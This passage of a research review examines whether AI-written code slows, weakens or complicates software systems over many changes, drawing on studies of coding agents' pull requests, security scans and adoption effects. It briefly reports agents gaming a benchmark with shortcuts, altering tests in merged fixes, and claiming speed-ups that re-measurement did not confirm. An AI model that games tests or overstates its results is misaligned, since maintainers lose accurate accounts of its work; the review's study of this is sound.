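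FBDetect has a separate method for gradual change. It removes daily and weekly patterns from a series, then compares the level at the start of a period with the level at the end. This catches some drift, but only over short periods. For the number of requests each server can handle, even the longer setting covers only 18 days and ignores drops of less than 5%. A service that lost 1% of this capacity every week would lose about 2.5% in 18 days, too little for an alert, and 41% in a year. Other monitoring would probably catch so large a loss, but FBDetect's baseline would fall along with the service's capacity, as the moving baseline did in the start-up example.

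FBDetect may find a performance loss that no single change caused. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real regressions that the system had not traced to a cause. They found no clear cause for 28 of them, most often because a new feature had arrived in many changes, none of which was the main source of the loss. New features are also expected to use more resources, so some of these losses were expected effects of features Meta wanted.

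FBDetect finds a slowdown only after it has reached production, so Meta also uses a platform to test changes before release. Chow, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *ServiceLab* that this platform has to detect regressions as small as 0.01%.

### The speed of short AI-written programs

Most research on the speed of AI-written code uses small, self-contained problems, and the results depend on which human code is used for comparison. Qi and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's solutions to 1,000 programming puzzles took 3.12 times as long to run as the reference solutions. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that *EffiBench-X*, which covers six languages, also found that models' code ran slower than human experts' code. But *EvoCodeBench* (2026), which compared newer models with everyone who had submitted a solution to the same problem, found that the models' accepted solutions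 were often faster than most human ones.

Neither comparison shows how much a large system would slow down. If a function accounts for 1% of the shop's running time, a version that takes 3.12 times as long makes the shop about 2.1% slower. If it accounts for 0.01%, the shop is about 0.02% slower, and no customer will notice. The puzzle studies don't measure how often AI tools put slow code in functions that account for much of a system's running time.

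### Agents' attempts to speed up real projects

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests meant to improve performance, written by six coding agents in 582 GitHub repositories. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Maintainers accepted pull requests more often from agents with a good record in their repository, but not more often when the pull request included a test.

A performance test can also be too loose to catch a later slowdown. The agent Devin rewrote a slow function in the calendar software Cal.com and reported that its running time had fallen from about 6 seconds to 70 ms. Devin's new test allowed two seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. If the function takes 70 ms in that test, it could take 14 times as long and still pass at the one-second limit. The maintainers merged the change after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the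 measurement.

Qi and colleagues repeated the measurements for 30 merged fixes. Eighteen worked as claimed, three gave a smaller improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the project's tests didn't cover. All 30 had changed a test, so they may not be typical of agents' fixes.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) found a lower success rate in *Below the Stopwatch*, whose sample wasn't limited to merged pull requests. They gave a second agent the code before and after each change, without the description, and had it write a program that ran the changed part. Of 82 pull requests, 32 made the code faster, 22 made it slower and 28 made no clear difference, which in most cases meant a change of less than about 5%. Those 28 could therefore include many slowdowns of 0.3%.

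One of the slower pull requests, by the agent Jules, made the photo program iPhotron use ready-made thumbnails. In a test with 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, the new version took 11 times as long as the old one, probably because it repeatedly listed the folder's contents. With an almost empty folder, the same change might well have looked like an improvement.

That example also shows a weakness of the study, since the second agent may have chosen conditions that the first was never meant to improve. Sehgal and colleagues call their percentages preliminary, and up to 15 of the 82 pull requests came from one repository. The study also had no human changes for comparison. People often fail to check their optimisations too. Qi and colleagues report that in the data of *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), 63.6% of human performance pull requests mentioned some validation,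 compared with 45.7% of the agents'.

### Benchmarks of optimisation

Benchmarks measure how much agents can speed up code when told to. According to Qi and colleagues, agents in 2025 achieved less than 23% of the experts' speed-up on the 498 tasks of *SWE-fficiency* (2025), which involve making real repositories faster.

Newer agents do well on *Accelerate Bench* (2026), although its tasks are different, so the scores aren't comparable. Two agents based on Claude models made the program at least twice as fast on 22 or more of the 32 tasks, while the other fourteen did so on 8 to 17. Correctness was a poor predictor of speed. GPT-6.1 Terra wrote a correct program for all 32 but scored lower than Kimi K3, which was correct on only 28.

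High scores on performance benchmarks can also be misleading. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) starts from code that its designers made slow on purpose, and some of the largest gains came from shortcuts that worked only in the benchmark. Even without such shortcuts, a score measures only what an agent does when speed is the goal. An agent that can halve a program's running time on request may still add one database query per gift card when asked to build a new account page.

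### Programs that slow down while they run

Researchers also use "software aging" in a different sense from Parnas's, to describe a program that gets worse during a single long run, for example because it never releases memory it no longer needs. Restarting it usually restores its performance, at least for a while.

Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had the AI app builder Bolt write four small web services and sent them requests for 50 hours. Memory use grew in all four, and one, a password manager for credit cards, gained about 1.5 GB. Response times rose in two services but fell in the other two despite the memory growth.

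A follow-up study, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), tested the same four kinds of service in three languages, each with a different AI tool, for 48 hours. Memory use grew significantly in 11 of the 12 programs. The fastest growth was about 4.4 MB an hour, or about 0.2 GB over the test, on a machine with 16 GB. Most automated tests would miss this because a ten-minute run would show less than 1 MB of growth.

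The evidence that AI is to blame is weak. The researchers measured memory for the whole operating system, so some of the growth may have come from outside the programs. They found comparable or stronger aging in similar human-written programs, though the programs differed too much for a firm comparison. Both studies tested finished, unchanging programs, so they measured decline over hours of use rather than over a series of accepted changes.

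### Whole systems over many changes

None of these studies tracks the speed of one system through a long series of AI-written changes, so it is still unproven that such changes slow whole systems over time, or slow them more than human changes would.

Performance regressions were common before coding agents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chen and Shang, who found at least one significant performance regression in 19.6% of the commits they tested from Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, and in 67.4% of those from the Java library RxJava. If agents cause regressions as often per change as people do but submit twice as many changes, a project will have twice as many regressions to find. Agents may also find and fix more of them, so the system won't necessarily be slower.

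A researcher could measure the net effect on performance by taking one version per month from projects that use agents heavily and from similar projects that don't. Every version would have to run the same workload on the same machines, in random order, enough times to average out the noise. The researcher would also have to separate waste from the extra computation that new features need.

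## Security of the system as a whole

Customers complain about a slow page, but a page that shows private data to the wrong people may bring no complaints for years.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of code that an attacker can use, such as a query that passes a customer's input to the database unfiltered. A developer can point to the line and correct it. Security posture is how exposed the whole system is to attack, beyond flaws in single lines. It depends largely on four things:

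- the number of entry points, meaning places where the system accepts requests from outside
- who may do what, for example whether support staff can change a card's balance
- which outside packages the system trusts, since code from other people usually runs with the same rights as the team's own
- how consistently the code checks access, so that every route to the same data applies the same rule

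A system's security can get worse without any new vulnerability. Suppose the gift-card shop lets its receipt program read the whole customer database because that is quicker to set up than access to one table. No line of that change contains a flaw, but if the receipt program later turns out to have a vulnerability, an attacker can reach every customer's data instead of a few receipts.

A system can also become less secure while its code stays the same, because somebody may discover a flaw in a package it has used for years. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring and security software, reported that 87% of organisations run software with known, exploitable vulnerabilities. That figure isn't specific to AI-written code.

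### Three changes that expose customers' data

Every page in the gift-card shop has a permission that determines who may open it. If a developer doesn't set one, a default applies, and only staff can open the page. Over a year, three developers make these changes:

1. A new endpoint, which is an address where the shop accepts requests. The support team wants to look up gift cards by number, so a developer adds a page that shows a card's balance and expiry date. She sets no permission, because the default already restricts the page to staff.
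2. A shared helper. Five pages each read card records with their own code, and a developer replaces all of it with one function that returns the whole record. The support page now also shows the buyer's name and email address, which the support team finds useful.
3. A broader default permission. The shop is adding dozens of pages for customers, and developers keep forgetting to open them up. A developer changes the default from staff to any logged-in customer.

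| Changes accepted | Who can open the support page | What the page shows | Private data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Staff | Balance, expiry date | No |
| Endpoint and helper | Staff | Balance, expiry date, buyer's name and email | No |
| Endpoint and default | Any customer | Balance, expiry date | No |
| Helper and default | (no such page) | – | No |
| All three | Any customer | Balance, expiry date, buyer's name and email | Yes |

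The checkout already shows a card's balance to anyone who enters its number, so the balance isn't private here, but the buyer's email address is. After all three changes, a customer who receives an anonymous gift card can find out who sent it.

No single change is clearly at fault, since undoing any of them would close the leak and each developer had a good reason for making theirs. The tests still pass because they check that staff can open the support page, and no test checks that customers are blocked from it.

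### Why a scanner reports nothing

When the default changes from "staff" to "customer", a scanner that reads only edited lines checks just that one line. Both values are valid settings, and the scanner doesn't read the support page, which is in another file.

Scanning the whole codebase might not help either. Security scanners mostly look for patterns that are dangerous almost anywhere. Showing a name to a logged-in customer is normal, and the shop's order page does this. To detect the leak, a tool would need the rule that only staff may see who bought a card, and the code doesn't contain that rule. The developer of the support page could have written the rule as a test that logs in as a customer, requests the page and checks that access is refused. That test would have passed until somebody changed the default, and would then have failed and blocked the change.

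Scanners also tend to miss defences that disappear. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, give three examples of requests that led an AI model to weaken a program:

- After a request to simplify the code, the model deleted the function that checked users' input. The program still built its database queries safely, so two scanners reported nothing new, but a layer of protection was gone.
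- After a request for better performance, it replaced specific error handling with a block that silently discarded errors.
- After a request for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

The problem may even be in code that should have changed but didn't. *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (Nussbaum, 2025) describes an AI-driven pull request that altered how several services show that a request is authorised. Its edits may all have been correct, but it missed one service that depended on the services it changed, and the resulting silent failure could have exposed internal endpoints.

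### Code that a model revises repeatedly

Two experiments measured security while a model kept revising the same program. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten samples of C and Java code in which scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each sample ten times, starting each time from its previous answer, with no human corrections. They did this with four kinds of request, producing 400 versions in 40 chains. Scanners and manual review found an average of 2.1 flaws per sample in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

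Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds of similar requests on 24 single-file Python and Java programs of 25 to 392 lines each. In 43.7% of their 96 GPT-4o chains, a scanner found more flaws at the end than at the start. In the table below, the flaw counts come from Shukla and colleagues and the last column from Chen and colleagues.

| Request | Distinct flaws, ten programs | Critical flaws | Chains that ended with more flaws |
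|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

Asking for security helped in both experiments but didn't prevent new flaws. Requests for performance produced the most critical flaws. In one chain, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round to save time.

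Neither experiment shows that people would have done better. A program that gains password recovery and several login methods has more places for flaws, whoever writes the code. The samples used by Shukla and colleagues also started with no known flaws, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. Their headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, can't be relative to the starting code, which had none, and they don't show how they calculated it.

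The results were milder when Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and counted only serious flaws. Between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains ended with more serious flaws than they started with, and the average change per program was close to zero. At least 96% of rounds added no serious flaw, so a reviewer who looked at a single round would rarely have seen a new one.

Chen and colleagues also tested checks after every round, using GPT-5-Nano. One gate rejected any version with new scanner findings, and no chain ended with an increase in the scanner's count of serious flaws. But a second model reviewing the code found hidden losses, such as missing defences, in 20.8% of those chains and in 12.5% of chains without a gate. The researchers suggest that the model treated a clean scan as safe enough and attempted larger rewrites.

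The data don't fully support that explanation. The percentages correspond to 20 and 12 chains out of 96, a difference that could be due to chance. A gate that combined the scan with tests had the same 12.5% rate as no gate. The result does show that hidden losses could occur even when every scan passed.

Chen and colleagues' own method lists a program's defences, such as input checks and permission checks, and rejects any version in which an important one is missing. It also runs the tests and the scanner and limits the size of each change. With this method, hidden losses fell to 2.1%. But it completed only 77% of the requested rounds and kept the old version in the rest, so some of the improvement may come from changing the code less.

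### Human-written and AI-written functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared 507,044 human-written functions from GitHub with functions that three models wrote from the same descriptions. They ran the same security scanner on both sets.

| Share of functions with a vulnerability | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (April 2023) | 8.0% | 8.2% |
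| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The models' functions were also much shorter. In Python, human functions averaged 12.7 lines and the models' averaged 4.5 to 6.9, so the models produced roughly three to four times as many flaws per line.

About 62% of the flaws in DeepSeek-Coder's Java code were leftover debugging code or log entries that could reveal sensitive information. A reviewer might well delete these. Flaws that could let an outsider run system commands are more worrying, and ChatGPT's Python code had six times as many of them as the human code. People more often failed to check for unusual conditions.

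The comparison favours the human code because it came from published projects where somebody may have reviewed and corrected it, whereas the models produced first drafts without seeing the rest of the project. The models are also old, but newer ones may not be much safer. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports tests of more than 100 models by the security company Veracode. The models passed an average of 56% of the security tasks, compared with 55% a year earlier. The best model in the summer 2026 data, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

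People don't reliably catch the models' mistakes. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* describes a trial in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked, but it didn't significantly improve the secure use of interfaces, and many participants didn't notice that their solutions were still insecure.

### Vendors' figures for whole companies

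Most of the figures for whole companies come from firms that sell a remedy. Apiiro, which sells software for managing security risks in code, compared AI-assisted code with conventionally written code in thousands of repositories from Fortune 50 companies, according to IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos but creating timebombs* (2025). Nussbaum, a product manager at Apiiro, claims that privilege escalation paths, which let someone with limited rights gain greater ones, rose by 322% and architectural design flaws by 153%, while syntax errors fell by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%.

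Apiiro published percentages without the counts behind them, so a 322% rise in escalation paths could mean from 5 to 21 or from 5,000 to 21,100. It also isn't clear whether the figures are adjusted for the amount of code. Nussbaum says that developers with AI made three to four times as many commits as their peers. If the figures are totals per developer, 4.2 times as many escalation paths would be only 5% to 40% more per commit, and design flaws per commit would have fallen. The companies' systems would still contain four times as many paths for an attacker to try.

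Apiiro also says that AI-generated code was adding over 10,000 security findings a month by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024. If the companies were using more AI, that number would rise even if the quality of the code stayed the same.

An earlier Apiiro article, *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025), comes closer to measuring overall security. It draws on data from dozens of large companies and reports a tenfold rise within a year in repositories with interfaces that lacked authorisation and input checks. Nussbaum attributes the rise to AI because AI use grew over the same period, but he doesn't compare companies that used AI with companies that didn't.

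New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) presents an opinion survey of 200 managers and executives at US organisations that use AI to write software. The survey was commissioned by New Relic, which sells tools for monitoring running software. 94% of respondents rated AI-generated code above human code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents over the past year. 28% reported new security vulnerabilities from AI-generated code in the last six months.

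The survey has no matching figure for human code. Since 82% of respondents said AI produced or substantially reworked more than half of their weekly code, 28% might even be low. New Relic also says AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues, but the number comes from CodeRabbit, another vendor. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then attributed it to New Relic's own study.

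### Fewer flaws per change, more in the system

Kraishan found security smells in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, which seems to contradict these figures. The volume of changes explains part of the conflict. A team that submits 1,000 pull requests at the human rate adds 46 with a smell. If agents help it submit 2,000 at the lower rate, it adds 58. The codebase therefore accumulates more flaws unless somebody removes them, even though each change is safer on average.

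The same arithmetic may reconcile the figures on leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Apiiro says that developers using AI exposed certain cloud credentials nearly twice as often as their peers, whereas Kraishan found fewer hardcoded credentials in agents' pull requests. If developers using AI leak twice as many credentials but make three or four times as many commits, they leak fewer per commit.

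The studies also examined different code. Cotroneo and colleagues scanned drafts from older models that had only a description to work from. The agents Kraishan studied could read the repository, and the people using them may have chosen simple tasks. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that the task can matter more than the author in code that sets up servers and networks. Across 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repository and period, agents introduced "sustainability smells", a category separate from security flaws, in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. The smells appeared mainly in changes that created new infrastructure.

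Kraishan acknowledges that his pattern search misses flaws that depend on context. All three changes to the gift-card shop would count as clean, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Agents could therefore write fewer flawed lines and still leave systems with more entry points and less consistent access checks. None of these studies tracked the security of comparable systems over time, so how often this happens is unknown.

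### Published vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Researchers at Georgia Tech count the flaws from AI-generated code that appear in CVE, a public catalogue that lists most published vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, they traced 6 new entries to such code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

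Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 such vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. One let people gain administrator rights in a program called MyTube without logging in. The list had not been extended past March when Panorama wrote about it, some time after mid-July.

The researchers linked 0.2% of the 46,831 security advisories they scanned to AI. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the count is a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Their method starts from the fix, and only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, had one. It also depends on traces that AI tools leave in a project's history, which developers can remove. Zhao cited OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, although the researchers could confirm AI involvement in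 only about 20 of them.

The rise from 6 to 35 doesn't show that AI-written code became less safe, because the amount of such code was also growing. People were also finding more flaws with AI's help. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports 1,061 vulnerabilities found this way in the first half of 2026, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them.

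The method also works poorly for flaws that arise from several changes. Vibe Security Radar traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the bug, using a tool that shows who last edited each line. If the gift-card shop closed its leak by restricting the support page to staff again, the trace would probably lead to the developer who added the page, even though it was safe when she wrote it.

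## Whether AI assistance causes the erosion and what it costs

Tracing a flaw to one commit can lead to the wrong developer, and finding the cause of a whole codebase's decline is even harder. Codebases eroded before AI tools existed, so a decline after a team adopts AI doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

The argument that AI assistance does lasting damage has three premises:

1. The quality of codebases falls after their developers adopt AI.
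2. The adoption causes the fall.
3. The lower quality makes later work harder.

Showing that AI assistance causes the erosion requires an estimate of how the same projects would have developed without AI. Measurements of later work are also needed to show that the erosion does harm, because a higher complexity score matters little if the code slows nobody down and causes no faults. GitClear's trends support the claim that quality is eroding, but they can't establish the cause or the harm.

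### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

He and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with a configuration file for Cursor, the AI code editor, and dated each project's adoption to the first commit that touched the file. After excluding projects with fewer than ten stars, they had 806 repositories, which had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

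The study compared the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that never adopted Cursor. It estimated each project's likelihood of adopting from its age and activity, including monthly figures for the previous six months. It then matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had a similar estimated likelihood.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed. Suppose the gift-card shop has 1,000 static-analysis warnings when it adopts Cursor and 1,430 six months later, while similar shops without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,100 over the same period. The shop would probably have reached about 1,100 without Cursor, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 30% increase over that number (1,430 ÷ 1,100 = 1.3).

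This works only if the adopters would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. Nobody can observe that directly, but He and colleagues found no significant divergence between the groups from six to two months before adoption.

| Measure for the whole project | Average effect of Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
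| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Duplicate lines as a share of all lines | +7.0% | No |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Cognitive complexity is SonarQube's score for how hard code is to understand, measured here for the whole codebase. The result for duplication is inconclusive because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 17%.

The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the gain in commits fell to 14.5%. After that, He and colleagues found no significant gain in lines or commits, but warnings and complexity stayed higher.

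### Whether growth itself is erosion

Both quality measures that rose significantly are totals, which normally increase as a codebase grows. Duplication is measured as a share, so it can stay the same as developers add code.

He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model of a project's monthly warnings or complexity, controlling for its size, the lines added that month and the previous month's warnings or complexity. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was 9% higher in projects that used Cursor than in comparable projects that didn't. Project size explained most of the remaining increase. Under this model, a project that doubles in size gets about 80% more warnings, whether or not it uses Cursor.

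The researchers concluded that projects that adopted AI assistance accumulated warnings mostly because they produced code faster, and that other projects growing at that speed accumulated them at about the same rate. But the adopters' code was more complex than its size alone would predict.

The 42% and 9% figures aren't directly comparable because the second model holds the previous month's complexity constant, which leaves out any increase that had already built up by then. He et al. also list lines of code among the controls for the first model, so controlling for size can't be the only reason the results differ.

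Whether growth counts as erosion depends on what the new code does, which line counts don't measure. Suppose the shop's code doubles in size because the shop now sells in ten countries. If warnings rise by 80%, there are slightly fewer per line than before, and the owner may think the expansion is worth the extra warnings. If the code doubles because agents have written second and third versions of functions it already had, the same increase in warnings comes with no benefit to customers.

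Which measure matters more also depends on who is affected. A developer who edits one function mainly has to deal with the code around it, so the number of problems per line matters more than the total. For security, the total matters more, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

### Agents in projects with and without earlier AI tools

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied a similar method to coding agents. (An IDE is a code editor with built-in development tools.) They treated a project's first pull request by an agent as the start of adoption, and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. All three also worked on the Cursor study, so this isn't an independent replication, but it covers different projects and tools.

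They divided the adopters into two groups. In 401 projects, they found no trace of an AI code editor at any time. Another 117 had configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf before their first agent pull request. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Measure | Agents were the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added per month | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
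| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Duplicate lines as a share of all lines | +7.9% | −0.9% |
| Comment lines as a share of all lines | +4.3% | +22.3%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |

In the first group, the gain in speed lasted longer than with Cursor. Six months after adoption, these projects were still adding at least 49% more lines per month than expected. In the second group, output rose briefly and then fell, and by the sixth month the projects were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected.

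The two estimates for warnings are similar, but the second is much less certain because the group is smaller. The true effect in that group could be anything from a 5% fall to a 49% rise.

The second group matters most for judging whether complexity rose only because developers added code faster. If it did, complexity should have stayed about level in these projects, which added no more code than expected. Instead it rose by 43%. But complexity in these projects was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused that early difference. The AI editors might have, or complexity may already have been following a different trend here than in the matched projects.

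### Other explanations for the same pattern

A team may adopt an AI tool because it is about to write a lot of code. Suppose the gift-card shop decides in March to build a mobile app and starts using Cursor to do it. Lines added, warnings and complexity would all have jumped in March even without Cursor. When the app is finished in May, output returns to normal, but the new code stays, with its warnings and complexity. This would look much like what He and colleagues found. Neither matching on past activity nor checking for earlier divergence can rule out this explanation, because the plan doesn't show up in the data before March.

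Matching also becomes harder when adopters differ a lot from other projects. In pairs of one adopter and one non-adopter, the model that He and colleagues used would score the adopter higher 83% to 91% of the time. For the model that Agarwal and colleagues used, the figure was 92% to 99%. The better a model can tell the groups apart, the fewer close matches there are. The 117 projects with earlier AI editors shared only 73 comparison projects.

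Other errors probably make the estimates too low. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor; the rest of the team may not have used it. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, so the Cursor study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included tools like ChatGPT.

He et al. repeated their analysis on projects where the people who edited the Cursor files, which contain instructions to the AI, had made at least 80% of the commits. They also looked separately at months in which developers were still changing those files. The rise in warnings and complexity was larger in both cases. This would be expected if Cursor caused the rise, but the teams using Cursor most might also have been in the middle of big projects, which could also explain the larger rise. The instructions in the files may themselves have affected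 the code.

Experiments that randomly assign AI tools avoid the selection problem, but they have measured little about codebases. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes three such trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week. The only stand-in for quality was the share of builds that succeeded, which was lower with Copilot at Accenture but not in the combined data. In a smaller experiment at ANZ Bank, Copilot users wrote code with fewer bugs and code smells (signs of poor structure), but the tasks were short algorithmic exercises.

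Another approach is to give agents work that people have already done. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents work through 963 pull requests from six Python projects in their original order. Even when the agents' code passed the tests, it added more cognitive complexity and technical debt than the human developers' code. The requirements were the same, so the difference can't be due to agents taking on more features. But the human code came from real projects, where reviewers may have asked for improvements before accepting it.

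The case that AI increases complexity is therefore stronger than the case that it increases warnings. Complexity rose significantly among the Cursor adopters and both groups of agent adopters, and agents also added more of it than people did when given the same work. Growth in the amount of code may explain most of the increase in warnings.

### Whether complexity slows later work

He et al. also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduces the number of lines its developers add the next month by about 39% (the model's coefficient is −0.718, and 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). Doubling warnings reduces it by about 33%.

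He and colleagues give larger figures, 64.5% and 50.3%. These appear to be conversion errors, since they are the increases that the same coefficients would give if complexity or warnings were halved.

As Cursor speeds up a project, the code becomes more complex, which slows the project down again. But this slowdown is too small to explain on its own why the gain in speed faded. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by 2.84. A 42% rise in complexity would reduce that by 22%, to about 2.2, so the project would still add more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain completely.

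He and colleagues say the mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole fade. They think many developers were excited at first, became frustrated when Cursor struggled with harder work, and then used it less or gave it up. In months when developers were still changing their Cursor files, adopters still added more lines than expected. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which AI tools from early 2025 did not make experienced open-source developers faster at their everyday tasks.

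Lines added are also a poor measure of how difficult the work has become. A developer who replaces six price functions with calls to a single one may spend a week on it and add hardly any lines. But a confusing codebase may lead developers to add more code because they can't find the function they need. Measuring difficulty properly requires giving people the same task in different codebases.

### A trial of the next developer

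Borg and colleagues did this in a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They used RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,500 lines of code, some of it deliberately poor. In the first stage, developers extended its search feature, 39 with AI tools and 37 without. In the second stage, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it again without AI. Seventy-five of them submitted working code.

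| Second stage | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. CodeHealth is a score that falls when code contains signs of poor structure, such as deeply nested branches. CodeScene, where Borg works, sells the tool that calculates it.

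The trial is good evidence against a large penalty for the next developer, at least after a single change to a small program, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The margin of error for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, which is over a fifth of the median time. Only a third of the people assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution. If those who struggled most gave up, the measured times would understate how hard the code was to extend.

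The result closest to how erosion works is that developers who extended AI-assisted code made an overly complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other group. The AI-assisted solutions more often had functions with several branches, and the next developer tended to add another branch for the new search option. The main function of the forge program in SlopCodeBench grew similarly. But developers extending AI-assisted code also removed complex functions more often (20% of cases, compared with 9%). Borg and colleagues compared many kinds of code smell, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

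The amount of code added was also a concern. The median AI user added fewer lines than the median non-user (123 compared with 166), but four AI users added more than 2,000 each. One added 10,788 lines to the 2,500-line program, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first stage. A score averaged over files can therefore be high even when the next developer has several times as much code to read.

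The experiment took place in late 2024. Participants mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The experiment also covered only one handover, so it could not have detected harm that is tiny for each change but adds up over a hundred changes.

### AI tools as the next developer

The next developer may well be an AI tool, and poor structure might affect it differently than a human. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to refactor 5,000 Python competition programs of 60 to 120 lines each, then ran each program's tests to see whether it still worked. Half the programs were "healthy", with a CodeHealth score of at least 9, and half scored lower. To save money, the researchers gave Claude only 1,000 of them.

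| Tool | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, with the same Claude model | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The first five models, all medium-sized, broke unhealthy programs significantly more often than healthy ones. Claude did too, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Stronger tools may handle poor code better, or the smaller sample may not have been enough to detect a real difference.

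A low CodeHealth score may also partly reflect the difficulty of the problem. Difficult competition problems tend to need more tangled solutions, which would be harder to refactor however well written. Even combined with two other measures, the score was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing programs that a model would break from those it wouldn't.

Single files also don't show what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones. Each milestone is a group of commits that serve one goal, and many milestones depend on earlier ones. Agents had to complete them in sequence, keeping the code they had already written.

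Agents' scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% on the sequences. The score rewards new features that work and penalizes breaking old ones, so it isn't a pass rate. The best model fully completed only 13.4% of milestones. Agents added working features at a steady rate throughout, but became less able over time to keep existing ones working. Early bugs carried over into later milestones that depended on the faulty code, until some agents stopped making progress. Agents that explored the codebase before editing and tested their work carefully did better.

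The fall combines the effects of inherited bugs and poorly structured code. If an agent breaks the shop's login and moves on, every later feature that needs a login will fail, even if the code is well structured. A team that ran its tests on every change would catch many of these bugs before they entered the codebase. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that agents' mistakes accumulate, but weaker evidence about the harm done by code that passed every check. In SlopCodeBench, the concentration of a program's complexity had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next round.

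*Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Tests that started each task from a clean codebase overestimated agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points because they left out the effects of the agents' earlier mistakes.

The third premise has the least direct support of the three. The only estimate for real projects relies on lines added, the randomised trial found no significant harm after one change, and the benchmarks don't separate poor structure from bugs.

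### The case that cheap rewriting makes erosion harmless
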